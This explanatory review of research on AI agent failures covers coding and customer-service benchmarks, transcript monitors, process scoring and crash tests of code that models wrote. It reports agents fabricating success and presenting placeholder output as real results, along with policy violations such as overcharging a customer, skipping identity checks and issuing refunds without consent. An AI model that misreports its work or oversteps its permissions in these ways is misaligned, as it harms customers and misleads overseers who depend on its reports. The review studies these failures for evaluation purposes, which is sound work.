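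The median failed run had 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in around step 12. Among failures that showed a sign before the run ended, the median first sign came around step 16. The median fix window, from decisive error to lock-in, was one step. This is much shorter than the gap between steps 7 and 12 because window lengths varied widely. About 39% of the runs locked in at the decisive error itself, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

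### "sudo: not found"

An agent can also receive an accurate message at once and misread it. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working in MiniSWE, had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` with particular access rights for a group of users. It began with this command:

```sh
sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared
```

The shell answered `sudo: not found`. The program `sudo` runs a command with administrator's rights, and the message means only that this program was not installed. In terms of error codes, the fault was a 2 (no such file), but the agent treated it as a 13 (no permission). It then tried a compound command:

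```sh
mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research
```

The same message came back. Since `&&` runs the second command only if the first has succeeded, the message showed that the folder now existed. The agent instead concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and moved its work to `/tmp`. It made the same mistake there with the same kind of command and ended up building everything in a folder under its home directory.

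The agent's final check listed the access rights. They were all set, but on the wrong folder. The path began with `/root`, the administrator's home directory, so the agent had almost certainly been running as the administrator all along and never needed `sudo`.

### Nine causes

The annotators gave each decisive error one cause:

| Group | Cause | What the agent did or met | Share of failed runs |
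|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | False premise | Acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Epistemic | Specification neglect | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Epistemic | Output misreading | Misinterpreted output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Epistemic | Ignored signal | Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Epistemic | Premature action | Acted before a basic check | 3.7% |
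| Competence | Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the field, tool or interface | 24.0% |
| Competence | Capability limitation | Chose a reasonable strategy but could not carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment | Environment blocker | Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| Environment | Other | Fitted none of the above | 0.6% |

In 57.9% of the failures, the agent had the necessary information but ignored, forgot or misread it. This epistemic group was the largest in all 21 systems, with shares between 44% and 80%.

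The percentages make the causes look more distinct than they are. Zhao and colleagues count the `sudo` run as a false premise, although it fits their definition of output misreading just as well. Both causes are in the same group, so reclassifying the run would not change the group totals. The distinction between a false premise and a knowledge gap matters more, because the two are in different groups and telling them apart requires guessing what the model knew. For example, an agent that relies on SQLite to enforce foreign keys may have neglected to check the setting or may not know that it exists.

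The shares also come from 21 systems that used seven models from 2025 and passed only 19% to 45% of their runs. Stronger models will have solved many of these tasks, and their remaining failures may have a different mix of causes. The mix varied even when the model was the same. Epistemic errors caused 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures in OpenHands and 80% in Terminus 2. They were the most common cause in every system, and that finding is more likely to hold up than any single percentage.

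### The same faults under two classifications

Chen and colleagues sorted errors by the name of the exception, while Zhao and colleagues sorted them by what led the agent to make them. Applied to the same faults, the two methods would give very different records:

| Fault | By exception name | By cause, if it made the run fail |
|---|---|---|
| Order for customer 99, foreign key enforced | IntegrityError | False premise |
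| Order for customer 99, foreign key not enforced | No record | False premise |
| Change of directory that silently went wrong | No record | False premise or output misreading |
| `sudo` not installed | No record, since the message lacks "Error:" | False premise |

An error's name identifies the part of the system that rejected an operation, and collecting names takes no judgement. But if someone switched off foreign key enforcement, the count of IntegrityErrors would fall while the data got worse.

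Classification by cause does not require an error message, so it can include the orphan row and the wrong folder. However, none of the nine causes refers to databases, files or processes, so the published shares do not show how many of the 1,184 failures involved a database. The environment group does not fill this gap, because it covers only obstacles outside the agent's control. The `sudo` run, for example, counts as epistemic even though it depended on a message about the operating environment.

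The two methods also suggest different remedies. Chen and colleagues attribute the database exceptions to a lack of database knowledge and recommend training. If most such exceptions came from false premises, it would help more to have the agent list the existing customers before writing to the database. The terminal study makes that plausible but does not test it, since it used other tasks and other agents. Zhao and colleagues have released their annotated runs, so someone could search them for exception names and check what caused each one.

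An error also counts as a cause only if the run fails. If the orphan row doesn't make any test fail, the run passes, and no annotator looks for its decisive error. Studying faulty processes in passing runs requires separate evidence.

### Recovery and fabricated success

In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Visible error signals were about as common in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%). But the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones.

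The gap is large, but the study's definitions may account for part of it. Failed runs often locked in early, which left little time for a response to count, and the annotators knew how each run had ended. The failed runs probably also included more hard tasks, where the right response is less obvious. The comparison doesn't show that prompting an agent to react to every message would close the gap.

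Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. In 24%, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps, and these runs account for 39% of all the steps wasted after lock-in. Such repairs waste computing time on a benchmark, but on a live database each one could be another write that someone has to find and undo.

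In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated success, claiming a result or a completed task based on false evidence. Li and colleagues describe the same behaviour, including placeholder output presented as real results, on tasks that none of their five models could solve. Their observation is only partly independent, because they supplied most of the runs in the later study and the two papers share two authors.

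Zhao and colleagues call fabrication a consequence of failure because 84% of it began at or after lock-in. The timing is limited evidence for this, since fabrication typically began exactly at the lock-in step. An agent that invents a result has also stopped trying to produce a real one, so in some runs the fabrication may have ended the chance of recovery. Either way, the agent's closing report is a poor guide to the state of the files or the database.

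Newer work suggests that recovery remains difficult. *ReTerm* (2026) describes a method for training terminal agents to recover from errors and tests it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The trained agent recovered more often than the untrained one from all five types of error studied. Still, its recovery rate was at most 32% for errors in planning, implementation, verification, and the management of time and other resources. The rate was higher only for command errors, such as invalid names or arguments, possibly because these usually produce an immediate message.

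### Detecting a failure while the agent works

If errors start early and show late, a second model monitoring the run might catch them. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the monitor. They cut off 300 failed and 300 successful runs at various points, which gave 2,659 partial runs. The monitor read each partial run without knowing the outcome and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in.

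The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it missed most failures. It flagged 18.2% of the partial runs that had locked in, meaning that failure was already final, when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when given its main requirements. It raised an alarm before lock-in in only 3.7% to 8.7% of the failures, and its median lead time was zero steps.

The requirements helped the monitor detect some causes much more than others. Detection of neglected requirements rose from 3% to 22% and of false premises from 15% to 32%, but detection of environment errors rose only from 38% to 42%. An obstacle in the environment tends to show in the agent's own struggles, whereas a folder built in the wrong place looks like normal work to a reader who doesn't know where it should be. The monitor could only read the transcript. One that could also run `pwd` or query the database might do better,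 since the evidence of a silent error is often in the system and not in the transcript.

An approach that needs fewer resources is to analyse the pattern of an agent's actions by fixed rules. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Graphectory, which turns a run into a graph. Each distinct action is a node, and arrows connect the actions in the order they happened. A repeated action leads back to its existing node and forms a loop. Rules assign each action to a phase: locating the bug, patching it or validating the patch. For example, running a test counts as locating before the first edit and as validating afterwards.

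The software analysed 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified in four minutes and found one in which the agent failed 183 times to edit the same file. A graph like this could show whether a repeated error line came from repeated attempts, which the recurrence ratio cannot do. It also makes runs easier for people to search. In *Graphectory Viewer*, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) asked five people questions about such runs. The participants answered 2 of 25 correctly with a plain log viewer and 21 of 25 with the graphs, although the questions favoured a visual display.

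Liu and colleagues also ran the analysis while the agent worked and warned it when it got stuck in a loop or skipped a phase. On tasks where such problems had persisted across repeated runs, the share solved rose by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest gain was from 2 to 6 tasks out of 17. The comparison also favoured the warnings, because without them a task counted as solved only if every repeated run solved it, while with them the agent apparently had one run per task.

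The rules can miss silent faults. GPT-5's website run would probably have looked healthy because the agent kept writing new pages, with no loop and no failed command until step 23.

### Whether one step decides a run

Labeling an error "decisive" implies that the run would have gone differently without it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as decisive if replacing that one action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. The three annotators had to imagine the corrected runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

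*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of these cases and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, so no single step stood out. *DoVer* also reports that different corrections could each rescue the same run. These runs came from teams of agents answering questions, often by browsing the web, and a coding agent's run may have a clearer structure.

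Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced imagination with measurement. They restored a failed coding run to an intermediate step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. This estimates V(t), the agent's chance of success after step t. The loss at a step is then:

drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

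In one run on matplotlib, a Python library for charts, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before step 6 and in 0 of 32 from just after it. Step 6 was only a file search, but it led the agent to the wrong part of the code.

The researchers did this for 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, with 15,576 continuations in total. They also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of the 95 marked steps that the researchers tested. In 30 of the 47 runs, it fell gradually, with no single step responsible for most of the loss. A person who labelled 30 of the runs did somewhat better than the models, but there was still no drop at 5 of the 10 tested steps that this person had marked.

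These results do not transfer directly to the terminal study. The labellers in the experiment looked for the first mistake without knowing how the run ended, while Zhao and colleagues asked for the error that determined a known failure and had two people check every label. The measurements do support Zhao and colleagues on two points. The largest drop came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and it usually occurred while the agent was still reading files, which is more consistent with a wrong belief than with a botched edit.

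The experiment does undermine the precision of a single number such as step 7. If the chance of success often falls over many steps, two annotators can agree on a step that didn't decide the outcome. Lock-in has a similar weakness because it is based on the one continuation that occurred. Shen and colleagues instead define a point of no return, after which the agent's chance of success stays below 15% with 95% confidence. Restarting GPT-5 repeatedly from step 7 of its website run would show how often it notices the wrong folder in time.

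## Passing runs with a faulty process

Zhao and colleagues' annotators traced causes only in failed runs, although most successful runs had also recovered from an error. Three 2026 studies looked for faults in runs that a benchmark had scored as successes and found them in 10.7%, 27–78% and 83% of those runs. The shares differ widely mainly because each study defines a fault differently. Few of the faults are known to be wrong or unsafe writes.

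### How AgentLens scores a run

AgentLens is software that compares a coding agent's run with other successful runs on the same task. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied it to 2,614 runs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Eight models produced the runs, all inside the OpenHands agent program.

The software first labels the intent of each step as exploration, implementation, verification, or orchestration (bookkeeping and reasoning). As in Graphectory, the labels come from fixed rules that depend partly on what the agent has already done. To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps and reached a consensus on 192. The rules matched the consensus on 93.8% of those steps.

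Next, the software merges five passing runs of a task into one graph, a prefix tree acceptor. It treats two steps as the same if, for example, they read overlapping lines of one file. Runs that start with the same steps share a path until they diverge, so each complete path is one known way to solve the task. The software never compares a run with a graph that includes that run. Only 47 of the 60 tasks had enough passing runs, which left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

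Finally, each run gets a score out of 100:

| Component | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25 | Share of the steps on the closest reference path that the run also took |
| Coherence | 25 | Steady progress, with few reversals and blind retries |
| Stage completeness | 18 | Share of the reference's phases that the run matched |
| Workflow similarity | 12 | Agreement with the reference on the order of phases |
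| Structural alignment | 10 | Agreement with the reference on individual steps and their order |
| Outcome | 10 | All 10 points for a pass, none for a failure |

Coherence is the only component that measures the agent's conduct without a reference:

coherence = forward moves ÷ (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries ÷ all moves)

A run with six forward moves, two backward moves, four moves within a phase and four blind retries gets a coherence score of 6/8 × (1 − 4/12), or about 0.5. A run that explores twice, edits and then tests gets 1. The shop's agent worked in a similar order, so it would probably score high too, despite the orphan row.

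A passing run with at least 70 points is "ideal", one with 47 to 70 is "solid", and one below 47 is a "lucky pass". The lower cutoff has a weak basis because Sahoo and colleagues chose it for a different formula, as the value that best separated passes from failures in a separate set of 278 runs. Since 65 of the 100 points measure resemblance to earlier successes, a low score can mean poor work or just an unusual approach.

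### Lucky passes

By this measure, 229 of the 1,136 passing runs were ideal (20.2%), 785 were solid (69.1%) and 122 were lucky (10.7%). With references rebuilt from a different selection of runs, the lucky share was 8.3%. A second set of automatic rules sorted the 122 lucky passes into five categories:

| Category | Runs | Mean steps | Runs without verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fix, never tested | 19 | 3.2 | 100% |
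| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 35.6 | 40% |
| Partial fix that the tests accepted | 41 | 12.1 | 44% |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 50.4 | 20% |
| Valid alternative approach | 15 | 15.5 | 13% |

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the 15 valid alternatives are not faulty, and excluding them lowers the lucky share to 9.4%. The five cases of excessive exploration wasted money but did not necessarily cause harm. In one, GPT-4.1 had to fix a line of Django code that saved a record without specifying the right database. It made the correct edit at step 6 and the tests passed at step 43, but it then reread the same directories for 57 more steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens.

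The 41 partial fixes are more worrying because code that passed its tests could still do damage later. But the software labels a fix partial when it has low overlap with the reference, and nobody checked those patches for remaining bugs. Some of the passes are also doubtful in one task, requests-1724, which supplied 16 of the 122 lucky runs. The paper describes one of these runs, by GPT-4.1, as having no edit, and another, by GPT-5.3-Codex, as creating a script to reproduce the bug without changing the source file. Either an edit is missing from the logs, or unrepaired code passed the tests.

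Redundant steps occurred in 57.2% of ideal runs but only 24.6% of lucky ones, probably because ideal runs were often longer and more thorough. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), the TraceProbe paper, reports the related finding that successful runs on the same benchmark differ in cost, in failed work and in when they make progress.

Ranking the models by the average score of their passing runs changes the position of all eight:

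| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by process score | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
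| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

The score covers only solved tasks, so GPT-4o's rise to third place does not make it the third-best coding model. The new ranking was the same on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, so easier tasks don't seem to explain it. Claude Opus 4.6 fell mainly because it often skipped testing. It produced 17 of the 19 short, untested fixes. Skipping tests is risky, but it does not make a correct four-step fix wrong.

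### Corrupt success

The second study concerns the customer service agents of τ-bench. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right final state but breaks a rule on the way. Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, separates an agent's reads, its writes and its messages to the customer, and then compares them with one another and with the written policy. Six checks act as gates:

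- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions follow the policy.
- **Policy faithfulness:** its statements about the policy are true.
- **Execution consistency:** it did what it claimed to do.
- **Data faithfulness:** it reported prices, dates and other data correctly.
- **Intent adherence:** it respected the customer's stated wishes.
- **Question fulfilment:** it answered direct questions or explained why not.

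Each of the six checks is scored 1 or 0, and the gated score is the product of those six values and the benchmark's own score. A single 0 therefore turns a success into a failure, whether the agent charged the wrong amount or misstated a baggage rule.

Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each retail and airline task of τ-bench, with GPT-5 as the judge:

| Model | Retail success, before and after gates | Rejected | Airline success, before and after gates | Rejected |
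|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 60% → 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% → 27% | 56% | 48% → 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% → 16% | 76% | 40% → 9% | 78% |

The gates rejected between 27% and 78% of the reported successes. In retail, they reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral. GPT-5 did best, but it judged its own runs, which may have helped it.

The researchers then read all 131 airline runs that the judge had rejected and confirmed 124 of the rejections. This is good evidence that the judge seldom rejected runs wrongly, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

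Some of these runs passed because the agent changed nothing. In one, a customer wanted to upgrade three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra. Mistral presented the price for one passenger, $1,197, as the total for all three and put the extra cost at $474. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended without Mistral making the change, which the customer would have discovered at check-in. The run passed because the reference solution also left the booking unchanged.

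### Broken rules in perfect runs

The third study, *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), tested AgentPex on 424 runs from τ²-bench. AgentPex uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check whether a run followed them. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

Of the 723 violations in the Claude sample, counting both passing and failing runs, 449 broke a rule about form, which told the agent not to write to the customer and call a function in the same message. The agent broke this rule about three times per run, so it could account for most of the 48. The paper doesn't report how many would remain without it.

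The agent also skipped a required calculator 11 times and did the arithmetic itself. Sharma and colleagues note that this could look like a feature when the answer is right. In 30 cases, the agent did not reread the data after changing it, which matters more because a write can fail silently. However, in the paper's main example, the requirement to reread came from a plan that AgentPex had generated, not from the airline's policy. The rules can also overlap, so one mistake may count twice.

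Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the sample is weak evidence about current models. Even the three models in the study differed sharply. GPT-4.1 combined text and a function call 29 times, while OpenAI's o4-mini never did. But only o4-mini skipped required authentication, changing accounts without verifying the customer's identity. It did so seven times, far fewer than 449, but this fault is much more serious.

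### How many of the faults are unsafe writes

A benchmark that compares whole databases catches many wrong writes. These include what *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) calls silent policy violations, which are forbidden changes that a function carries out without an error, such as the wrong number of paid bags in τ-bench. Such a write normally makes the run fail, so most unsafe writes in passing runs are ones where the result was right but the customer had not agreed to it or the agent had not checked that it was allowed.

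Cao and colleagues give no count of such writes. Their tables for the 131 airline runs add up to 178 errors:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| False statements about policy or data | 95 |
| Actions that violated the policy | 50 |
| Mismatches between claims and actions | 22 |
| Neglected wishes or questions | 11 |

More than half of the errors were false statements. Policy violations included unauthorised offers and needless transfers to human staff, which changed no booking. The mismatches were mostly promises the agent didn't carry out.

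Three of the eight runs that the paper describes in detail contain an unsafe write. In one, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69, got the customer's consent, and charged $209. In the other two, Kimi tried to send a refund to a travel certificate, as the customer had asked, and when the system rejected this, sent it to a gift card without asking again. One of the refunds was for $2,580. All three runs passed because their final bookings and payments matched those in the benchmark's expected result.

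AgentLens has no category for damaged data, so none of its 122 lucky passes is known to include an unsafe write. The clearest examples in AgentPex are the seven times o4-mini skipped authentication, but the paper does not report how many of those runs passed.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) offers a better measure. It studies runs in which an agent skips a required check but reaches the right result by luck. For example, the shop's policy might forbid cancelling an order that has shipped. An agent that cancels an order without looking up its status breaks the policy, but the database still ends up correct if the order hasn't shipped.

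*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies this idea to individual writes. In passing runs by an ordinary agent on τ²-bench, 25.4% of successful writes in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the retail tasks lacked at least one required earlier read. These figures are the most relevant here because every case involves a write. They show that the agent skipped some of the required checking and might have made the same write when it was forbidden. They don't show that the writes themselves were wrong, since all the runs ended correctly. The measure also depends on a fixed list of required reads, and it was not useful in the telecom tasks, where it was zero for every agent.

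*LEANGUARD* (2026) got a lower count because it used a narrower definition. Its judge flagged a run only if an executed function call broke the policy, and it flagged 9.7% of τ²-bench runs, including failed ones. The calls that broke authorisation rules included 338 writes without the customer's confirmation and 268 calls that acted on something the customer didn't own. Some calls were in both groups.

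None of these figures covers coding agents, which can use any command to write to a database. Sharma and colleagues say it is not yet known whether software agents break rules at similar rates.

### Grading the process or the outcome

Experts can disagree on whether an unusual way of completing a task is a fault. *Soteria* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which GPT-5.4-mini had to cancel two airline reservations. The model upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both. *Soteria* classes the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit, but the benchmark gave the run full credit. The upgrade also changed the database, so the reference solution probably includes it.

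Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports the reverse. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the policy, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. Anthropic has found that requiring a fixed sequence of steps is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not expect. It believes that grading what an agent produced is often better than grading the path it took.

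In the AgentLens results, roughly 53% of the passing runs followed a coherent route that had little overlap with the reference. A grader that required the reference steps would have rejected these correct solutions unless it had many more reference runs to compare them with.

The main reply is that checking the final state can reveal faults only in the part the grader inspects, and a patch leaves out the database. Sahoo and colleagues add that habits which are harmless on a benchmark may be dangerous when actions are irreversible. An agent that retries a file edit until it works loses time, but one that retries a payment may charge the customer twice. They also point out that developers often train new models on every passing run, including those that passed by luck. They have not yet tested whether leaving out the lucky runs would produce better agents.

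The two sides are closer in practice than in their slogans. Anthropic also recommends reading transcripts, and its example of a coding task combines tests with a check of the security logs and a list of required function calls. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against rigid sequences on complex tasks, but proposes a judge to assess whether the chosen steps solved the problem safely. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) tests for right answers reached by a wrong path, but lets the workflow's owner decide whether an extra search is acceptable.

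A rule that bans particular actions lets the agent choose how to do the task, while a required sequence of steps excludes good solutions along with bad ones. The rule "No charge above the amount the customer accepted" would have stopped Mistral's $209 upgrade and nothing else in that run. For the shop, a rule that the agent must remove its own test data would catch the orphan row, however the agent repaired the order page.

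## Crash tests of database and file code written by models

A rule about an agent's conduct cannot prevent damage from the code the agent leaves behind, such as a patch that does harm only if a crash interrupts it between two writes. In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) tested 9,100 solutions that ten models wrote for 24 backend tasks for this weakness. They crashed each solution just before its writes and then ran it again, under two settings of the same database library. Of the database code that never left data half-updated under the first setting, 54% left it half-updated under the second.

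### One refund or two

The paper's main example is an online shop that refunds an order of 50 by adding the amount to the customer's credit. This simplified function makes the two writes in the same order:

```python
def refund(conn, order_id):
    status, customer, total = conn.execute(
        "SELECT status, customer_id, total FROM orders WHERE id = ?",
        (order_id,)).fetchone()
    if status == "refunded":
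        return
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + ? WHERE id = ?",
                 (total, customer))
    # the server restarts here
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = ?",
                 (order_id,))
    conn.commit()
```

The caller passes the function its database connection, `conn`, and decides which transaction mode the connection uses. According to the documentation for Python's *sqlite3* module, the module by default opens a transaction automatically before an `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` or `REPLACE` statement. If the caller sets `isolation_level=None`, the module opens no transactions and SQLite runs in autocommit mode.

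1. The `SELECT` reads a status of "paid" and a total of 50. The function carries on, because the order has not had a refund yet.
2. The first `UPDATE` adds 50 to the customer's credit. In the default mode, this change is provisional until `commit()`. In autocommit mode, SQLite saves it at once.
3. The server restarts. In the default mode, SQLite discards the unfinished transaction and the credit goes back to 0. In autocommit mode, the credit stays at 50, although the order's status is still "paid".
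4. An operator notices the failed job and runs it again. The function reads "paid" in both modes, so it adds 50 and marks the order as refunded.

| | Default mode | Autocommit mode |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refund | credit 0, paid | credit 0, paid |
| After the crash | credit 0, paid | credit 50, paid |
| After the re-run | credit 50, refunded | credit 100, refunded |

The restart may leave a message in the server's log, but the second refund raises no exception. A credit of 100 breaks no integrity constraint, and in autocommit mode the final `commit()` does nothing. An ordinary test would not find the fault in either mode, because without a crash both modes end with a credit of 50 and a refunded order. In the default mode, a crash test would not find it either.

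### A block that looks like a transaction

Python developers often group their writes like this:

```python
with conn:
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 50 WHERE id = 1")
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = 10")
```

The `with` statement never opens a transaction, although the indentation suggests that the two writes belong together. It acts only when the block ends, committing an open transaction if the block succeeded and rolling it back after an exception. If no transaction is open, it does nothing. In the default mode, the first `UPDATE` opens a transaction, so the two writes are committed or rolled back together. In autocommit mode, SQLite has already saved each write by the time the block ends, so the `with` statement can't roll them back.

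This has misled people for a long time. Murray (2013) reported the problem to Python's developers in *The sqlite3 context manager does not work with isolation_level=None*. A later forum thread, *Should we deprecate the sqlite3 context manager?*, notes that many people have assumed the block starts a transaction. The Django equivalent, `with transaction.atomic():`, does start one, according to Django's *Database transactions*, so a developer who knows it could easily expect the same of `with conn:`.

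Running `BEGIN` before the first write fixes the problem because it opens a transaction in either mode. SQLite refuses a second `BEGIN` inside an open transaction, so a function that others may call inside their own transaction should first check whether one is open.

### Tasks, models and crashes

The 24 tasks are short requests like those a developer might give a coding assistant, such as placing an order or importing customers from a file. Five involve only files and eleven only a database. The other eight change a database and also do something outside it, such as sending an email or storing a file. The prompts specify the function's name and inputs, the business rule, and the table layout if there is one.

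Six of the models are code models, from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B to Qwen3-Coder-30B, that the researchers ran on their own hardware. They accessed the other four on remote servers through programming interfaces (APIs): Gemma 4 26B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5. The API models are mostly larger and newer, and they reason before answering, so a gap between the two groups can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

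Every model answered each task ten times in up to four versions, which differed by one sentence:

- **Plain:** no addition.
- **Production:** a remark that the code will run in production.
- **Explicit:** a request to keep data consistent after a crash and make re-runs safe.
- **Mode stated:** a note that the connection is in autocommit mode, for the 19 database tasks only.

That makes 91 combinations of task and version, and 9,100 solutions from ten models with ten samples each.

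The test software first runs a solution normally and continues only if the result is correct. It then repeats the run many times, each time crashing it just before a different database statement, commit, file change or email. Within a loop, it tests only the first, middle and last iterations. Some crashes raise an error that the code can catch, while others kill the process. After each crash, the software runs the solution again with the same inputs and inspects the data.

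Mahmud and colleagues call data half-updated when only some of the changes that belong together have taken effect. They sort working solutions into three classes:

- **Unsafe:** in the default mode, at least one crash leaves the data half-updated.
- **Safe by accident:** no crash does so in the default mode, but one does in autocommit mode, or the code does not work there at all.
- **Safe by design:** no crash leaves the data half-updated in either mode.

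The refund function is safe by accident. For most tasks, the class depends on the data right after the crash, before the re-run. Eight tasks, such as sending queued emails, exist to finish interrupted work, so a re-run that fails or repeats work also counts as unsafe. For the other tasks, the study counts repeated work separately, so code in the "safe by design" class can still charge a customer twice.

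These verdicts are more repeatable than the annotators' judgements in the studies of whole runs. Repeating all 202,401 crash scenarios in the study gave the same outcome in every one. Two people judged 48 randomly chosen verdicts without seeing the software's evidence, and both agreed with the software on 43. The disagreements on the other five were about definitions, mainly whether a leftover file that no database record refers to should count as damage.

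### Safety that belongs to the library

The 54% (95% interval 41% to 66%) comes from 1,092 working solutions to the database tasks under the plain prompt. All of this code works in autocommit mode if nothing interrupts it. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. It was 65% for the local models as a group and 44% for the API models.

Each solution serves as its own control, so the result does not depend on comparing one model with another. But on tasks that use only a database, 70% of the code that looked safe in the default mode was safe by accident, compared with 3% on tasks with an outside effect.

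How the code handled transactions explains most of the rest:

| Transaction style | Share of working database code | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|
| No transaction control | 70% | 42% |
| `with conn:` block | 12% | 73% |
| Explicit `BEGIN` | 19% | 0% |

About three quarters of the accidentally safe code therefore had no transaction control, and the rest used `with` blocks. Code with an explicit `BEGIN` can still be unsafe, for example if it sends an email, which a rollback cannot undo.

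Python's module does not open a transaction for a change to a table's structure, so its default mode protects the task of adding a column no better than autocommit does. On this task, 98% of the local models' working code was unsafe. On the ten other database-only tasks, at most 12% of all the models' working code was unsafe in the default mode, but between 39% and 95% was safe by accident. The 39% was for transferring money, the standard textbook example of a transaction.

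The word "accident" is open to dispute. Django's documentation notes that Python's standard for database modules requires autocommit to be off initially, so a function that relies on an automatic transaction follows the usual convention. Psycopg's *Transactions management* describes the same default in a widely used PostgreSQL driver. Python's developers also plan to change its own default so that a transaction is always open, which would protect the refund function. Mahmud and colleagues reply that a function that calls `commit()` to end a transaction should also begin it explicitly. They agree that the models did nothing wrong under the plain prompt, which mentions neither crashes nor the mode.

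The study's best evidence that autocommit is an ordinary setting is that Django uses `isolation_level=None` for its SQLite connections. But Django has its own interface for database access, so a function written for a plain `sqlite3` connection would rarely receive one that Django manages. The example shows that many programs use autocommit, but not how often code like the refund function runs in it. The study also did not measure how often real programs crash between two writes.

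### Files and emails

Files have no hidden transaction to protect them, and 68% of working code on the five file tasks was unsafe. The share was only 1% for appending to a ledger, but between 79% and 91% for saving a user setting, archiving files, counting page views and changing a configuration option.

The number of steps probably explains this. Appending a line takes one write, so a crash cannot leave the change half done. To change a setting, simple code opens the file for writing, which empties it, and then writes the new contents. A crash between those two steps leaves the file empty and loses every other setting.

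Programs usually protect a file by writing the new version to a temporary file, forcing it onto the disk, and then renaming it over the old one. If the program crashes during this sequence, it leaves either the complete old file or the complete new one. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) explains that Git updates its references this way, but that a completed rename may not yet have reached the disk. Mahmud and colleagues stopped programs but did not simulate power failures, so the shares they report as unsafe are minimums.

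People wrote code that depended on its environment's guarantees before language models did. Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, found 60 crash vulnerabilities in 11 widely used systems, including Git, PostgreSQL and SQLite. Whether these caused damage depended on the file system and its settings. *Safe by Accident* has no human comparison group, so its figures do not show that models write worse code than developers.

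In the tasks with an outside effect, a similar share of working code (60%) was unsafe. The share ranged from 24% for sending queued emails to 100% for storing an uploaded file. A typical email solution sends a message and then records it as sent. If it crashes between those two steps, the re-run finds no record and sends the message again.

Reversing the order causes a different fault, because if the code crashes after writing the record but before sending the email, the customer never receives it. Django's `on_commit()` has this weakness too, since it sends the email only after the database has saved its changes. An idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that a repeat has no further effect, solves the problem. The code sends the email first with a fixed key, and if the re-run sends it again, the email service drops the duplicate. The prompts stated that the email client accepted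 such keys, and using one took a single extra argument, but many solutions left it out. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied similar duplicates in the live actions of agents.

Across all 24 tasks, 39% of working plain-prompt code was unsafe in the default mode. The rate was 8% for database tasks and 68% for file tasks. These separate rates are more informative than the total, which depends heavily on the mix of tasks, and the mix is not a sample of real programming work.

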